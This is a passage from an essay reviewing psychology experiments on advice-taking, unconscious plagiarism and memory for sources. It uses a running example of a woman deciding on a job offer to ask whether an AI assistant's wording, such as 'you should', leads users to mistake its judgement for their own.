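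Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. The average across those two groups moved from 25.3 to 16.9, towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people about seven points in the generous direction, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution. They conclude that people defer to advice if it "seems good enough", checking it for obvious faults but not really weighing the reasons. Krügel and colleagues also found that adding a justification made no difference in a separate study of a life-and-death dilemma.

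This is strong evidence that people can adopt a recommendation without getting any reasons from the adviser, but weaker evidence that they have no reasons. Anyone can see why $300 is better than $200, and a bare recommendation might prompt people to think about the money and work out the reasons themselves. If so, some participants who seemed to be deferring did part of the reasoning and could honestly have said that the reasons were their own.

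The wording also differed between the groups. The advice without reasons began "I recommend that you", whereas the advice with good reasons did not use the first person and opened with what selling for $300 would allow "you" to do. If leaving out the speaker made advice much more persuasive, the version with good reasons should have had two advantages, its reasons and its wording, but it did no better. The experiment did not test wording, though, because the texts differed in almost everything else, and neither result shows whom participants credited.

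In a follow-up question that came closer, the researchers asked whether participants would have given the same answer regardless of the recommendation. Agreement did not differ detectably between the three groups, even though the absurd advice had moved people in the opposite direction from the rest. But the question is about influence, and a person could say they would have answered differently without the advice and still regard the final judgement as their own.

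### People who have no first estimate

The biggest obstacle to applying this research to chatbots is that participants in a judge-adviser experiment commit to an answer before they see the advice. This gives them something to defend and a number to start from. It also gives them a record, so a person who said 1,000 and now says 1,200 can see that the advice made a difference.

Many people ask a chatbot a question because they don't have an answer yet, and ordinary chat interfaces don't require one. Nobody seems to have measured how often users form a view first. For those who don't, the weight of advice can't be calculated, because both differences in the formula are measured from a first estimate. More importantly, they have no opinion of their own to overvalue, so egocentric discounting, which may protect people who have already made up their minds from an assistant's mistakes, can't protect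 them.

In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants read the advice before giving any answer, which is closer to normal use. However, the researchers chose dilemmas for the second experiment partly because the advice on them had been effective in the first, so the first experiment's results can't be compared directly with those of the later experiments.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money by being accurate. Paying for accuracy made people more willing to say they didn't know, with or without advice. When participants could choose whether to see the AI's advice, they asked for it much less often if money was at stake. Dana may be right to stay undecided for now, but an answer that begins "You should take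 it" makes it easy for her to make up her mind anyway.

### Right and wrong answers, and confidence in both

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult an AI system before committing to an answer. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

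In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use a chatbot as much or as little as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
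| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

These figures include questions on which participants never opened the chat. When participants consulted the chatbot, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, with an average rating of 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Those who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

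In another experiment, the researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had got it right. This raised the share of wrong AI answers that participants rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were better at resisting bad advice when they could see the results.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They count a participant as surrendering whenever the participant consults the AI, gets a wrong answer and repeats it. Across the experiments, this happened in 73.2% of the cases in which participants consulted the AI and it was wrong. But a participant counted this way may have copied "10 cents" without thinking, read the explanation carefully and been fooled by it, or thought of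 10 cents before opening the chat. The last explanation is plausible because the AI's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. Asking participants for an answer before they consulted the AI would have helped to separate these cases, but it would also have made the experiment less like ordinary use.

The paper goes further and describes surrender as adopting the AI's judgement as one's own. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that the person does this "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Someone worried about an assistant saying "you should" would most like to know whether this claim about attribution is true, but the experiments did not test it. They measured how often people used the chatbot, whether they followed it, how accurate they were, how confident they felt, and traits such as trust in AI, but not whose answer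 participants thought they were giving.

Shaw and Nave's participants might have felt surer because they mistook the chatbot's reasoning for their own, or because they trusted the chatbot. Trust can raise confidence without that mistake. People who use a calculator for long division are more confident in the result than if they had done it by hand, but they don't believe they did the division themselves. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by asking participants after each question who had worked out the answer.

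### What misattribution could do to a number

Suppose the new employer asks Dana what salary she wants. She has no figure in mind, so she asks the assistant, which suggests 100,000. She adopts the figure and, a few weeks later, thinks of it as her own estimate. Then a colleague who knows the industry tells her that 60,000 is more realistic.

If Dana treats 100,000 as her own opinion and gives the colleague's advice a typical weight of 0.3, she moves 30% of the way from one to the other (in thousands):

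100 + 0.3 × (60 − 100) = 88

If she remembers that both figures came from other people, and considers them equally good, she should take the average:

(100 + 60) / 2 = 80

So the misattribution would reduce the influence of the colleague's advice by 8,000. This is a prediction based on the judge-adviser experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it with an AI assistant.

The difference between the two results also depends heavily on the weight of advice. It equals 0.5 minus that weight, multiplied by the 40,000 between the figures. With the meta-analytic average of 0.39, Dana would end up at 84,400 and the difference would shrink to 4,400. With the 0.55 that Bailey and colleagues found for subjective and uncertain questions, she would end up at 78,000, below the simple average. She may also find it easier to give up an adopted figure than one she worked out herself, since she was never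 very committed to it.

Even a result of 88,000 would not prove that Dana had misattributed anything. If anchoring explains egocentric discounting, she could stay close to 100,000 because she heard it first, while still remembering who said it. If access to reasons explains it, she might favour the assistant's figure because it came with four paragraphs of explanation and the colleague's came with one sentence. She might also think that the assistant knows more about salaries. Whom she credits with the figure should matter only if discounting comes from self-regard or from caution towards others.

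A proper test would keep the figures, the reasons and the order the same, and change only whose opinion people think the first figure is.

### Changing whose argument people think it is

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), participants solved a series of reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments that other people had supposedly given for different answers to the same problems. In one case, the researchers had secretly swapped the two and presented the participant's own argument as someone else's.

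Some participants noticed the swap. Of those who didn't, more than half rejected their own earlier argument. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong, so they weren't just being hostile to a stranger. Thinking the argument was someone else's seems to have made them check it more carefully.

This suggests that people would also be less critical of an assistant's argument if they believed it was their own. A later study by the same group, *Vigilant Conservatism in Evaluating Communicated Information* (2018), supports this for opinions. Participants gave an opinion and then saw it next to somebody else's. On some questions the researchers switched the labels, so that participants took the other person's opinion for their own and their own for advice. They tended to favour whichever opinion they believed was theirs. This also counts against the idea that people discount advice only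 because they don't know the reasons behind it, since when the labels were switched, participants' actual reasons supported the opinion labelled as advice.

These studies suggest that Dana would assess a judgement less critically if she wrongly believed it was her own than if it were labelled as the assistant's. They don't show that she would make that mistake. The researchers induced it by deceiving people about something they had written minutes before, whereas wording such as "you should" would have to cause it without a false label.

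The timing also differs. When Dana first reads the assistant's argument, she knows where it came from, so she should be as critical of it as of anyone else's. The experiments on moral advice suggest that people may not be very critical of such advice. Any extra leniency would come only after she had forgotten the source, for instance when her partner asks in the spring why they are moving and she goes over the reasons again. By then she may have told several people about her decision, which gives her another motive not to examine the reasons closely.

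## Experiments on remembering whose idea it was

Dana may forget by the spring that an assistant supplied her reasons. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied a similar mistake, called cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism, in which people present someone else's idea and sincerely believe it is their own. People in these experiments also attribute their own ideas to others. But they become much more likely to claim someone else's idea once they have worked on it themselves, as Dana will if she thinks the advice over.

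### How people work out a source

The standard explanation is the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. It describes the clues people use to infer where a memory came from. Perceptual detail, such as the sound of a voice, suggests that an idea came from outside, as does remembering where they were when they heard it. Traces of mental effort suggest that they thought of it themselves.

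Most of these judgements are quick and automatic, but people can also check them. Dana might reason that she can't have discovered the direct train herself, since she had never looked at a timetable. If the details have faded and she doesn't check, she will rely on how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind, and neither is a good guide to where it came from.

An assistant's advice probably leaves few clues of the first kind. The assistant has no voice unless Dana uses a voice feature, and one chat looks much like another. Meanwhile, she puts a good deal of mental effort into describing her situation and following the reply.

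### Claiming ideas and giving them away

Brown and Murphy (1989) devised the standard experiment. Members of a group take turns offering answers to a problem. Later, each person tries to recall their own answers and then to think of new ones. In both tasks, people include some of the other members' answers. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives the rate as 3 to 9%. Some of these may not have been real mistakes, because participants had to give a fixed number of answers and could have knowingly written down other people's.

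People can also plagiarise from a machine. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, but the task was also different, so the computer may not have been the reason for the difference.

How easily people can tell the sources apart does seem to matter. *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm* (Landau and Marsh, 1997) found that people claimed more of their partner's solutions as their own when the two sets of solutions were hard to distinguish than when they were easy to distinguish. An "I think" could therefore help Dana if it made the assistant's advice stand out in her memory, but she would have to remember the wording and not just the gist.

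Brown and Murphy's design can detect people claiming others' ideas but not crediting others with their own, because nobody has to recall what the others said. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) measured both mistakes in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*. In one experiment, pairs of people took turns naming things such as fruits and sports, then tried to recall both sets of answers and say which were whose. After a day, they credited their partner with 6.3% of their own answers and themselves with 9.4% of their partner's. After a week, the figures were 17.2% and 22.1%. The difference between the two kinds of mistake was not statistically reliable.

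So people who forget where an idea came from don't automatically credit themselves. Participants also credited their partner with more of the answers that neither of them had given, which fits a bias known as "it had to be you". When Dana only vaguely remembers a reason for moving, she may be as likely to credit the assistant with it as herself.

People may also know where an idea came from but not stop to think about it. Shearer (2004), in *Unconscious Plagiarism Within the Couple*, describes an experiment by Marsh, Landau and Hicks in which people trying to think of new solutions repeated old ones 21% of the time. When the researchers asked where each solution had come from, participants claimed the repeated ones as their own no more than about 6% of the time. If a friend asked Dana "Was that your idea?", the question might be enough to remind her of the chat.

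### Improving an idea and merely imagining it

Real disputes over ideas usually involve people who have spent time developing them, so Stark, Perfect and Newstead at the University of Plymouth studied what happens between hearing an idea and recalling it. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, they had people imagine some of a group's ideas, think of improvements to others and simply hear others again. Improving an idea made people up to three times as likely to claim it as their own later, while imagining it made no difference.

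*Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) reports two further experiments on students in groups of four. In the first, the students took turns thinking of unusual uses for objects such as a brick. In the second, they suggested ways to improve their university, the city centre and student life. Each student then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas, to suit either themselves or an older person. A week later, the students tried to recall the ideas they had originally contributed. The table shows what share of the ideas they listed had come from somebody else.

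| What students had done with the ideas | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved them for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved them for an older person | 36.2% | 41.1% |

These figures are shares of the ideas students listed, and students didn't list very many. In the first experiment, each student had improved 24 of other people's ideas and, on average, claimed fewer than three of them as their own.

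The same researchers have ruled out several explanations for the effect. The greater detail of improved ideas doesn't explain it, because people who imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved were no more likely to claim them. The quality of the ideas doesn't explain it either. When the researchers gave participants arbitrary ratings that supposedly came from a panel, the ratings didn't affect how often people claimed an idea as their own, but the number of improvements did. Personal relevance is also ruled out, because improving an idea for an older person had the same effect as improving it for oneself.

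The remaining explanation is that the effort of improving an idea feels much like the effort of thinking of it and leaves similar traces in memory, so people later confuse the two. According to Perfect and Stark, the effect persisted when participants could earn money by avoiding mistakes and when the test asked directly for the source. After two rounds of improvement, people claimed up to 13 times as many ideas as they otherwise would. The friend's question might not help Dana much if she has spent weeks refining the plan.

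One argument for worrying about the wording "you should take it" was that "you" helps Dana imagine making the move. If, as the results for imagined ideas suggest, picturing an idea doesn't lead people to claim it as their own, that argument is much weaker. It still has some force, because participants rated how easily they could imagine an idea and did not necessarily picture themselves carrying it out.

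Misattribution is an unreliable sign of careless thinking. Suppose Dana takes the assistant's suggestion, works out that she could sublet her flat for six months and negotiates a later start date. This kind of reflection makes a borrowed judgement her own, but it also makes her likely to forget who suggested it. Someone who says "the assistant told me to" may remember the source so well because they followed the advice without thinking it through.

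### Ideas from people who seem to know

People might be more inclined to take an assistant's ideas for their own if they trust it. Bink et al. (1999), in *The credibility of a source influences the rate of unconscious plagiarism*, gave participants ideas for reducing traffic accidents, some supposedly from traffic planners and some from first-year college students. When participants then tried to think of new ideas, they repeated more of the planners' ideas than the students'. When asked, they remembered the sources of both sets equally well. The difference in repetition disappeared in a third experiment, in which participants worked out the implications of each idea when they first saw it.

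Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, separated the effects of a source's credibility from those of improving its ideas. They paired participants with an actor who claimed to be an expert on one of two topics but offered the same ideas in either case. The actor's supposed expertise was linked to how often participants repeated the actor's ideas as new ones, but not to how often they listed them as their own earlier contributions. Improving the ideas affected how often participants listed them as their own, but not how often they repeated them as new.

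If this holds for AI systems, trusting an assistant should make Dana more likely to recall one of its suggestions later and take it for a new idea, but not more likely to say the suggestion was hers when she thinks back to the chat itself.

### "You should" from a partner

Shearer's master's thesis used advice on real personal problems, which is much closer to advice on whether to move than unusual uses for a brick are. It studied 35 couples who had been dating for at least four months. Each person described two of their own problems, and their partner wrote advice on them. The experimenters then rewrote every piece of advice to begin with "You should", the wording at issue here, and read it to the person with the problem.

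After some other tasks, participants listed ways of dealing with their problems. When an item closely matched the partner's advice, Shearer looked at whose idea the participant said it was and how long they reported having had it. Participants claimed some of their partner's advice as their own, more often when the problem was in an area where they felt more experienced than their partner and usually made the decisions.

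Shearer's explanation is that people protect their self-esteem by forgetting that they needed help with something they consider themselves good at. A simpler possibility is that people who know a subject well have often thought of the obvious advice already. Someone who hears "You should spend less on eating out" and says that they had the idea a month ago may be right. This can't be checked, because participants did not write down their own solutions before hearing their partner's.

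The thesis therefore offers some evidence that people can hear "you should" and still claim the advice as their own idea afterwards. It can't show that the wording made this more likely, because nobody heard "I think you should" for comparison.

### Ideas from a chatbot, a week later

Zindulka and colleagues ran the most thorough study of this kind of memory with an AI system. Their 184 participants, all in the United States or Britain, had to come up with five ideas for solving each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or help people spot scam emails. Each idea was one to three keywords long. Participants worked alone on half of the problems and had to use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini on the other half, where they could enter ideas only by pasting text from the chatbot.

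Participants then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again with the chatbot for half. This produced four combinations, including chatbot ideas that participants explained in their own words and participants' own ideas that the chatbot explained. Nobody told them there would be a memory test.

About a week later, the participants saw the 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never worked on. If they recognised a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the text. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

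| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |
| Own | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |

The last row is striking because participants did worse than chance. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and participants had written the sentence, they said the idea was their own 62.3% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time.

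Participants had little sense of when this was happening. When both the idea and the wording were their own, they were about 11 points more confident when they were right about whose idea it was than when they were wrong. When they had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they were no more confident when they were right. At the end of the study, they also overestimated how well they had done, by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Dana's confidence that a reason was hers is therefore not much evidence that it was. These results are also a problem for disclosure rules that rely on people's memory of how they used AI.

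Participants made mistakes in both directions here too. They credited the chatbot with 36.0% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence, so people who use AI may also undervalue their own contributions.

### Memory or inference?

However, the test showed participants the sentences but not the original keywords. Someone who recognised their own writing could have reasoned, "I wrote this, so I must have thought of it." That would be a mistake about the source, but not necessarily a false memory of having had the idea.

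This table rearranges the results to show how much the sentence mattered. It gives the share of cases in which participants said the idea was their own.

| | Participant wrote the sentence | Chatbot wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's idea | 92.4% | 64.0% |
| Chatbot's idea | 62.3% | 20.7% |

Changing only who had the idea changes the figure by 30 or 43 percentage points, and changing only who wrote the sentence changes it by 28 or 42 points. So who wrote the sentence affected people's answers about whose idea it was almost as much as who had the idea.

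The improvement effect could explain part of this, since writing a sentence about a chatbot's idea takes the same kind of effort as improving it. But it doesn't easily explain why people credited the chatbot with their own ideas when it wrote the sentence, because they had still made the effort of thinking of them. Both mistakes make sense if people inferred whose idea it was from who wrote the sentence, so that inference probably explains a large part of the result.

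Zindulka and colleagues defend their interpretation by pointing out that participants did better than chance in every combination but one and were usually more confident when they were right. Participants were also much better at identifying the source of the sentences than people in other studies are at detecting AI-written text, where accuracy is typically 50 to 55%. These results show that participants weren't just guessing, but they could still have inferred the source by recognising their own style, and felt quite confident about it. More than half of them said that style could help them decide. Recognising one's own writing should also be easier than telling a stranger's from a chatbot's, which could explain why they did better than people in the other studies.

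The researchers also fitted a second model, designed to separate memory from guessing. It treats each answer as the result of several steps:

1. The participant recognises the sentence or doesn't. The model puts the chance of recognition at 86%.
2. If they recognise it, they may also remember the source. The chance is 39% for ideas and 62% for sentences.
3. If they don't remember the source, they guess. They guess "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences.

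So participants truly remembered where an idea came from only about two times in five, and otherwise leaned slightly towards crediting themselves. But the model uses the same average rates for all four combinations. For a chatbot idea that someone recognises, it implies a correct answer about 65% of the time:

0.39 + (0.61 × 0.43) ≈ 0.65

The actual figure was 79.3% when the chatbot had also written the sentence and 37.7% when the participant had. People who remembered nothing would have been right 43% of the time if they had guessed at the model's average rate. To do worse than that, participants must have leaned towards answering "on my own" when they saw a sentence they had written. The model supports the claim that memory for ideas was poor overall, but it can't explain the most striking result. The researchers acknowledge that it misses some of the variation between individual items.

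If the test showed only the keywords, participants could no longer use the style of the sentence as a clue. A high rate of claiming the chatbot's ideas as their own would then be much better evidence of a failure of memory.

The two answer options, "on my own" and "with AI support", were also crude, because the second covered everything from a hint to a finished answer. A participant who asked for a dozen suggestions and chose the best five would have been right to answer "with AI support", but that answer did not show that the participant had also contributed.

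### People who only read

Zindulka and colleagues asked people to distinguish their own work from a chatbot's. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) studied whether people remember that something they read came from an AI system. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements, each on a mock-up of one of six websites. Three of the sites had AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia. In a surprise test, participants saw the 84 statements and 42 new ones, and said whether each was new and, if not, which site it had come from.

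The researchers tested whether people who had forgotten that a fact came from ChatGPT still remembered that it came from an AI system. If they did, they should guess another AI system more often than Wikipedia. After allowing for guesswork, the researchers estimated that participants who had forgotten the site still remembered that it was an AI one 0% of the time, and that it was a human one 12% of the time. Participants were good at recognising the statements themselves.

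This doesn't necessarily mean that people are especially bad at remembering when information came from AI. Participants hardly ever remembered the specific site either, and Metzger and colleagues accept that participants may have paid no attention to the sources. A person cramming for a quiz has little reason to notice them. Participants also couldn't claim a fact as their own, because that wasn't one of the answer options.

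The comparison suggests two ways in which Dana could forget that something came from the assistant. She might learn a fact about the new city, such as the price of a tram pass, and later not know whether she got it from an assistant, a website or a friend. Metzger and colleagues observed this kind of forgetting, which is mostly harmless because she still knows that she didn't make the fact up. But if the assistant gives her a reason for moving and she forgets where it came from, she could plausibly believe it was her own idea, because it is the sort of thing she could have thought of herself.

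### Putting advice in one's own words

Suppose the assistant tells Dana, "You should take it, because you can always move back but the offer won't come again." That evening she writes to her partner, "I keep thinking that we could come home if we hated it, but I'd never get this chance again." She has put the assistant's idea in her own words, the combination that Zindulka and colleagues' participants got wrong most often. If she rereads the message in the spring, she will have the same misleading clue that they had. The experiment's weakness as a test of memory therefore makes it a fairly good imitation of people consulting their own notes.

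If she only talked to her partner, she would have no message to reread, and the improvement effect would have to explain more of the case. Explaining a reason, defending it and adding to it all take effort. Repeating the reason might not be enough to make her think it was hers, because people who only heard an idea again were less likely to claim it than people who had improved it.

The 62.3% figure doesn't apply directly to Dana. Participants dealt with 40 ideas in one sitting, on problems that mostly had little to do with their own lives, whereas she has one decision that matters a great deal. She may well remember the evening she asked about it. But several months will pass instead of a week, and Hollins and colleagues found that mistakes increased considerably even between one day and seven.

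Recommendations may also differ from ideas. The chatbot either suggested "live agent" as a feature for a transport app or it didn't. But Dana was already considering whether to take the job when she opened the assistant, so she could only have got from it the view that taking the job was the better option, and perhaps some of the reasons. The experiments are more informative about the reasons than about the verdict, because a reason such as "you can always move back" is a distinct idea that she either had or hadn't thought of.

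This changes the likely ranking of the five ways the assistant could word its answer. If Dana sends the draft email unchanged, both the idea and the words are the assistant's, and Zindulka and colleagues' participants correctly identified the source of such ideas 79.3% of the time. The draft may therefore be less risky than it looked when we considered only that Dana is its sole speaker. "You should take it" and "I would take it" could be riskier, because she can't send either to her new employer and has to write the acceptance herself.

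## Experiments that change the wording of AI answers

In several experiments, people got much the same answer or advice in different words. Some changes of wording affected how much people trusted or followed the advice, and others made no detectable difference. None of the experiments asked participants whether the judgement they ended up with was their own or the AI's, so they provide only indirect evidence about the worry over "you should".

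### Doubt with and without an "I"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer unaided. Everyone could look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of them wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023.

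One group saw plain answers beginning "Yes" or "No". In a second group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third, half began with one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI, so its agreement figure measures how often people reached the same answer as the AI on their own.

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Desire to use the system (1–5) |
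|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | | |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| Doubt with "I" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |

Answers that expressed doubt with "I" ("I'm not sure") differed reliably from plain answers in all four columns, while answers that expressed it impersonally ("It's not clear") did not differ reliably in any. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of doubt directly, the only reliable difference was in people's desire to use the system. The differences in agreement and accuracy could easily be due to chance, so the pronoun may not have affected either.

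Another comparison in the same experiment suggests the opposite. Each group that saw answers expressing doubt also saw some without it. Impersonal doubt lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while doubt expressed with "I" lowered it only from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not statistically reliable. The phrases also differed in more than the pronoun, since some of the first-person ones included "I would guess" and none of the impersonal ones referred to guessing.

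Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which a program, ShapeBot, explained its recommendations using either "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks". The wording affected how much people relied on the program. "ShapeBot thinks" names the source at least as clearly as "I think" does, so the pronoun must affect people in some way other than by identifying whose opinion it is.

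In research on persuasion between people, Oba and Berger found that statements expressing doubt were more persuasive in the first person ("I feel like") than in an impersonal form ("It feels like"). According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator?*, the first-person version is more persuasive because it makes the speaker seem more confident.

That looks like the opposite of the result for the medical questions, where people agreed less with answers that expressed doubt using "I" than with plain answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person may strengthen any message, making a warning more off-putting and a recommendation more convincing. They therefore advise caution about first-person expressions of confidence. If they are right, "I would take it" should influence Dana more than "the better option is to take it", although their data are too weak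 to establish this.

All this research on AI answers is now fairly old. The Copilot replies date from 2023, and people have since had years of practice with chatbots. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current assistant.

### "I" against "the system"

A larger experiment, reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), found that the pronoun had almost no effect. In it, 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions to a simulated chatbot, which introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The pronoun made no overall difference to how human-like or trustworthy people considered the chatbot, how accurate they thought its answers were, or whether they would check them elsewhere. Adding a synthetic voice did make the chatbot seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate.

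The pronoun did matter for particular topics. With "I", people rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. However, the statistical model measured the effect for each topic against the average for all five, so a gain for medication had to be offset by losses elsewhere. "I" may have lowered the career ratings only slightly, or not at all, so this result isn't a strong reason for Dana, who is asking about her career, to distrust "I would take it".

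*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared 1,530 adults from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, trusted the chatbot least. The chatbot's use of "I" again had no overall effect, and the generations did not respond to it differently. The study used the same design as the 2024 one and may have included some of the same participants, so it may not be an independent replication.

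In both experiments, the AI answers used "I" to report the result of a search. "Here's what I found" gives no opinion, so we can infer little from it about phrases that do, such as "I would take it".

In Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues' *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), 350 people marked the parts of chatbot answers that seemed human-like and then rewrote the answers to seem less human-like. They said that phrases such as "I think" made a system seem "like it has a brain or is conscious". But some also marked value judgements that contained no "I", and one described a passage as "subjective advice". Leaving out "I" may therefore not be enough to hide that a recommendation is somebody's opinion.

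Pronouns are also only a small part of a chatbot's style, which itself seems to have modest effects. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs for a financial-advice chatbot. Human-like writing did the most to make the chatbot seem human-like, but the designs together explained less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that a chatbot designed to be more human-like did not seem more intelligent or competent. It seemed more human-like to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not reliably to people in Egypt, India or Japan.

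### Being told what to do

The best evidence on "you should" comes from an experiment about bad habits. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to go against a good resolution, for instance by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to talk them out of it in one of three styles:

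- **Direct**, such as "You should save your money instead."
- **Polite**, with phrases such as "have you considered" or "you might consider".
- **A feigned slip**, in which the chatbot let its disapproval show and then corrected itself.

On seven-point scales, people rated the direct style more threatening to their freedom than the polite one (2.75 against 2.00) and less persuasive (2.62 against 3.44). They said they would change their plans after 10.8% of the direct conversations and 32.7% of the polite ones. They found the feigned slip as threatening as the direct style, and its persuasiveness fell between that of the other two.

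This supports the argument that "you should" reminds people that somebody else is talking. One participant complained that the direct chatbot was "dictating its own ideas". Another, who had the polite version, said that its tone made them "feel like I was in charge of my final decision". The polite wording was more persuasive, and it seems to have left at least some people with a stronger sense that the decision was theirs. A polite suggestion may therefore carry a greater risk of misattribution than an order.

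One participant's reaction to the direct style complicates this. They said they would probably vote because the chatbot had reminded them that voting was important, not because it had "ordered me to". They knew the chatbot had prompted them but still regarded the reason as their own. They may well have been right, since the scenario told participants that they had already resolved to do the right thing.

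Many of the polite messages also used the word "you", so the experiment didn't isolate its effect. Those messages often gave a reason for the alternative too, or said that the chatbot respected the person's choice. The chatbot always contradicted a plan, whereas Dana has asked for an opinion and hasn't decided anything. In Hashemi Novin's thesis, directness had no independent effect on whether people followed a chatbot's advice, so people may resent "you should" mainly when it opposes what they want.

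Research on arguments between people supports that reading. Hussein and Tormala analysed more than 272,000 comments from two political forums on Reddit (described in Gelfand, 2023, *Yes “We” Can*). Moderators were more likely to remove comments containing "you" and less likely to remove those containing "we". In experiments, people were also less willing to engage with the writer of a hostile message if it said "you". *You Versus We*, Hussein and Tormala's paper, attributes this to "you" sounding aggressive.

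Hussein limits the claim to conflicts, and Gelfand notes that earlier studies found "you" more persuasive in neutral or friendly messages. "You" also seems to be more persuasive when it means people in general. Bryn Mawr College's *How do subtle shifts in perspective shape the way we make* reports that this use makes arguments more effective, especially for open-minded people. Dana's chat is friendly, so "you should take it" could easily persuade her without annoying her.

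An assistant could also say "we". *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis by Oleksa (2026), tested this by giving 108 people chatbot advice on four moral dilemmas. One chatbot treated each dilemma as a shared problem ("Let's think through how we should weigh this"), another was warm and sympathetic, and a third was neutral. The weight participants gave the advice did not differ reliably between the chatbots. But participants hardly noticed any difference between the three, so the thesis can't show whether a more obvious "we" would have had an effect.

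### Close to the question of whose judgement it was

These experiments measured trust, liking, agreement and intentions. Of the four things that can happen to Dana, they cover influence and sometimes adoption. Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring attribution, although they were not trying to.

The researchers asked participants why they thought the system had expressed doubt. Among those who had seen doubt phrased with "I", 20.7% blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who had seen impersonal doubt. The impersonal group was more likely to say that the question was hard or that the available information was unreliable or contradictory (51.5% against 41.3%).

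This is what we would expect from the argument about the missing speaker. "I'm not sure" seems to have led some people to attribute the doubt to the system, while "It's not clear" led them to attribute it to the problem. But the evidence is thin. The percentages amount to about 19 people against 7, and the researchers got them by sorting written comments into categories. Participants were also explaining doubt they knew was a machine's, so they would not have mistaken it for their own.

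Kim and colleagues also asked participants what they had based each answer on. Participants could choose several options, including the AI's answer, their own reading of the sources it linked to, and their own internet search. They chose the AI's answer 77.3% of the time when the AI expressed no doubt, 64.8% when some of its answers expressed doubt using "I", and 72.3% when some expressed doubt impersonally. These differences were not reliable. Participants who chose the AI's answer could still have regarded the conclusion as their own, since they were only naming a source of information.

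Depending on the group, participants said that they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles, as one participant admitted doing. Even so, people seem to have claimed more checking than they did, which is a reason not to rely on self-reports alone when measuring how much of the thinking people did themselves.

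### A clearer source may also be more persuasive

Adding "I think" to "you should take it" would make it clearer whose view it is. Oba and Berger's results suggest it might also make the advice more persuasive.

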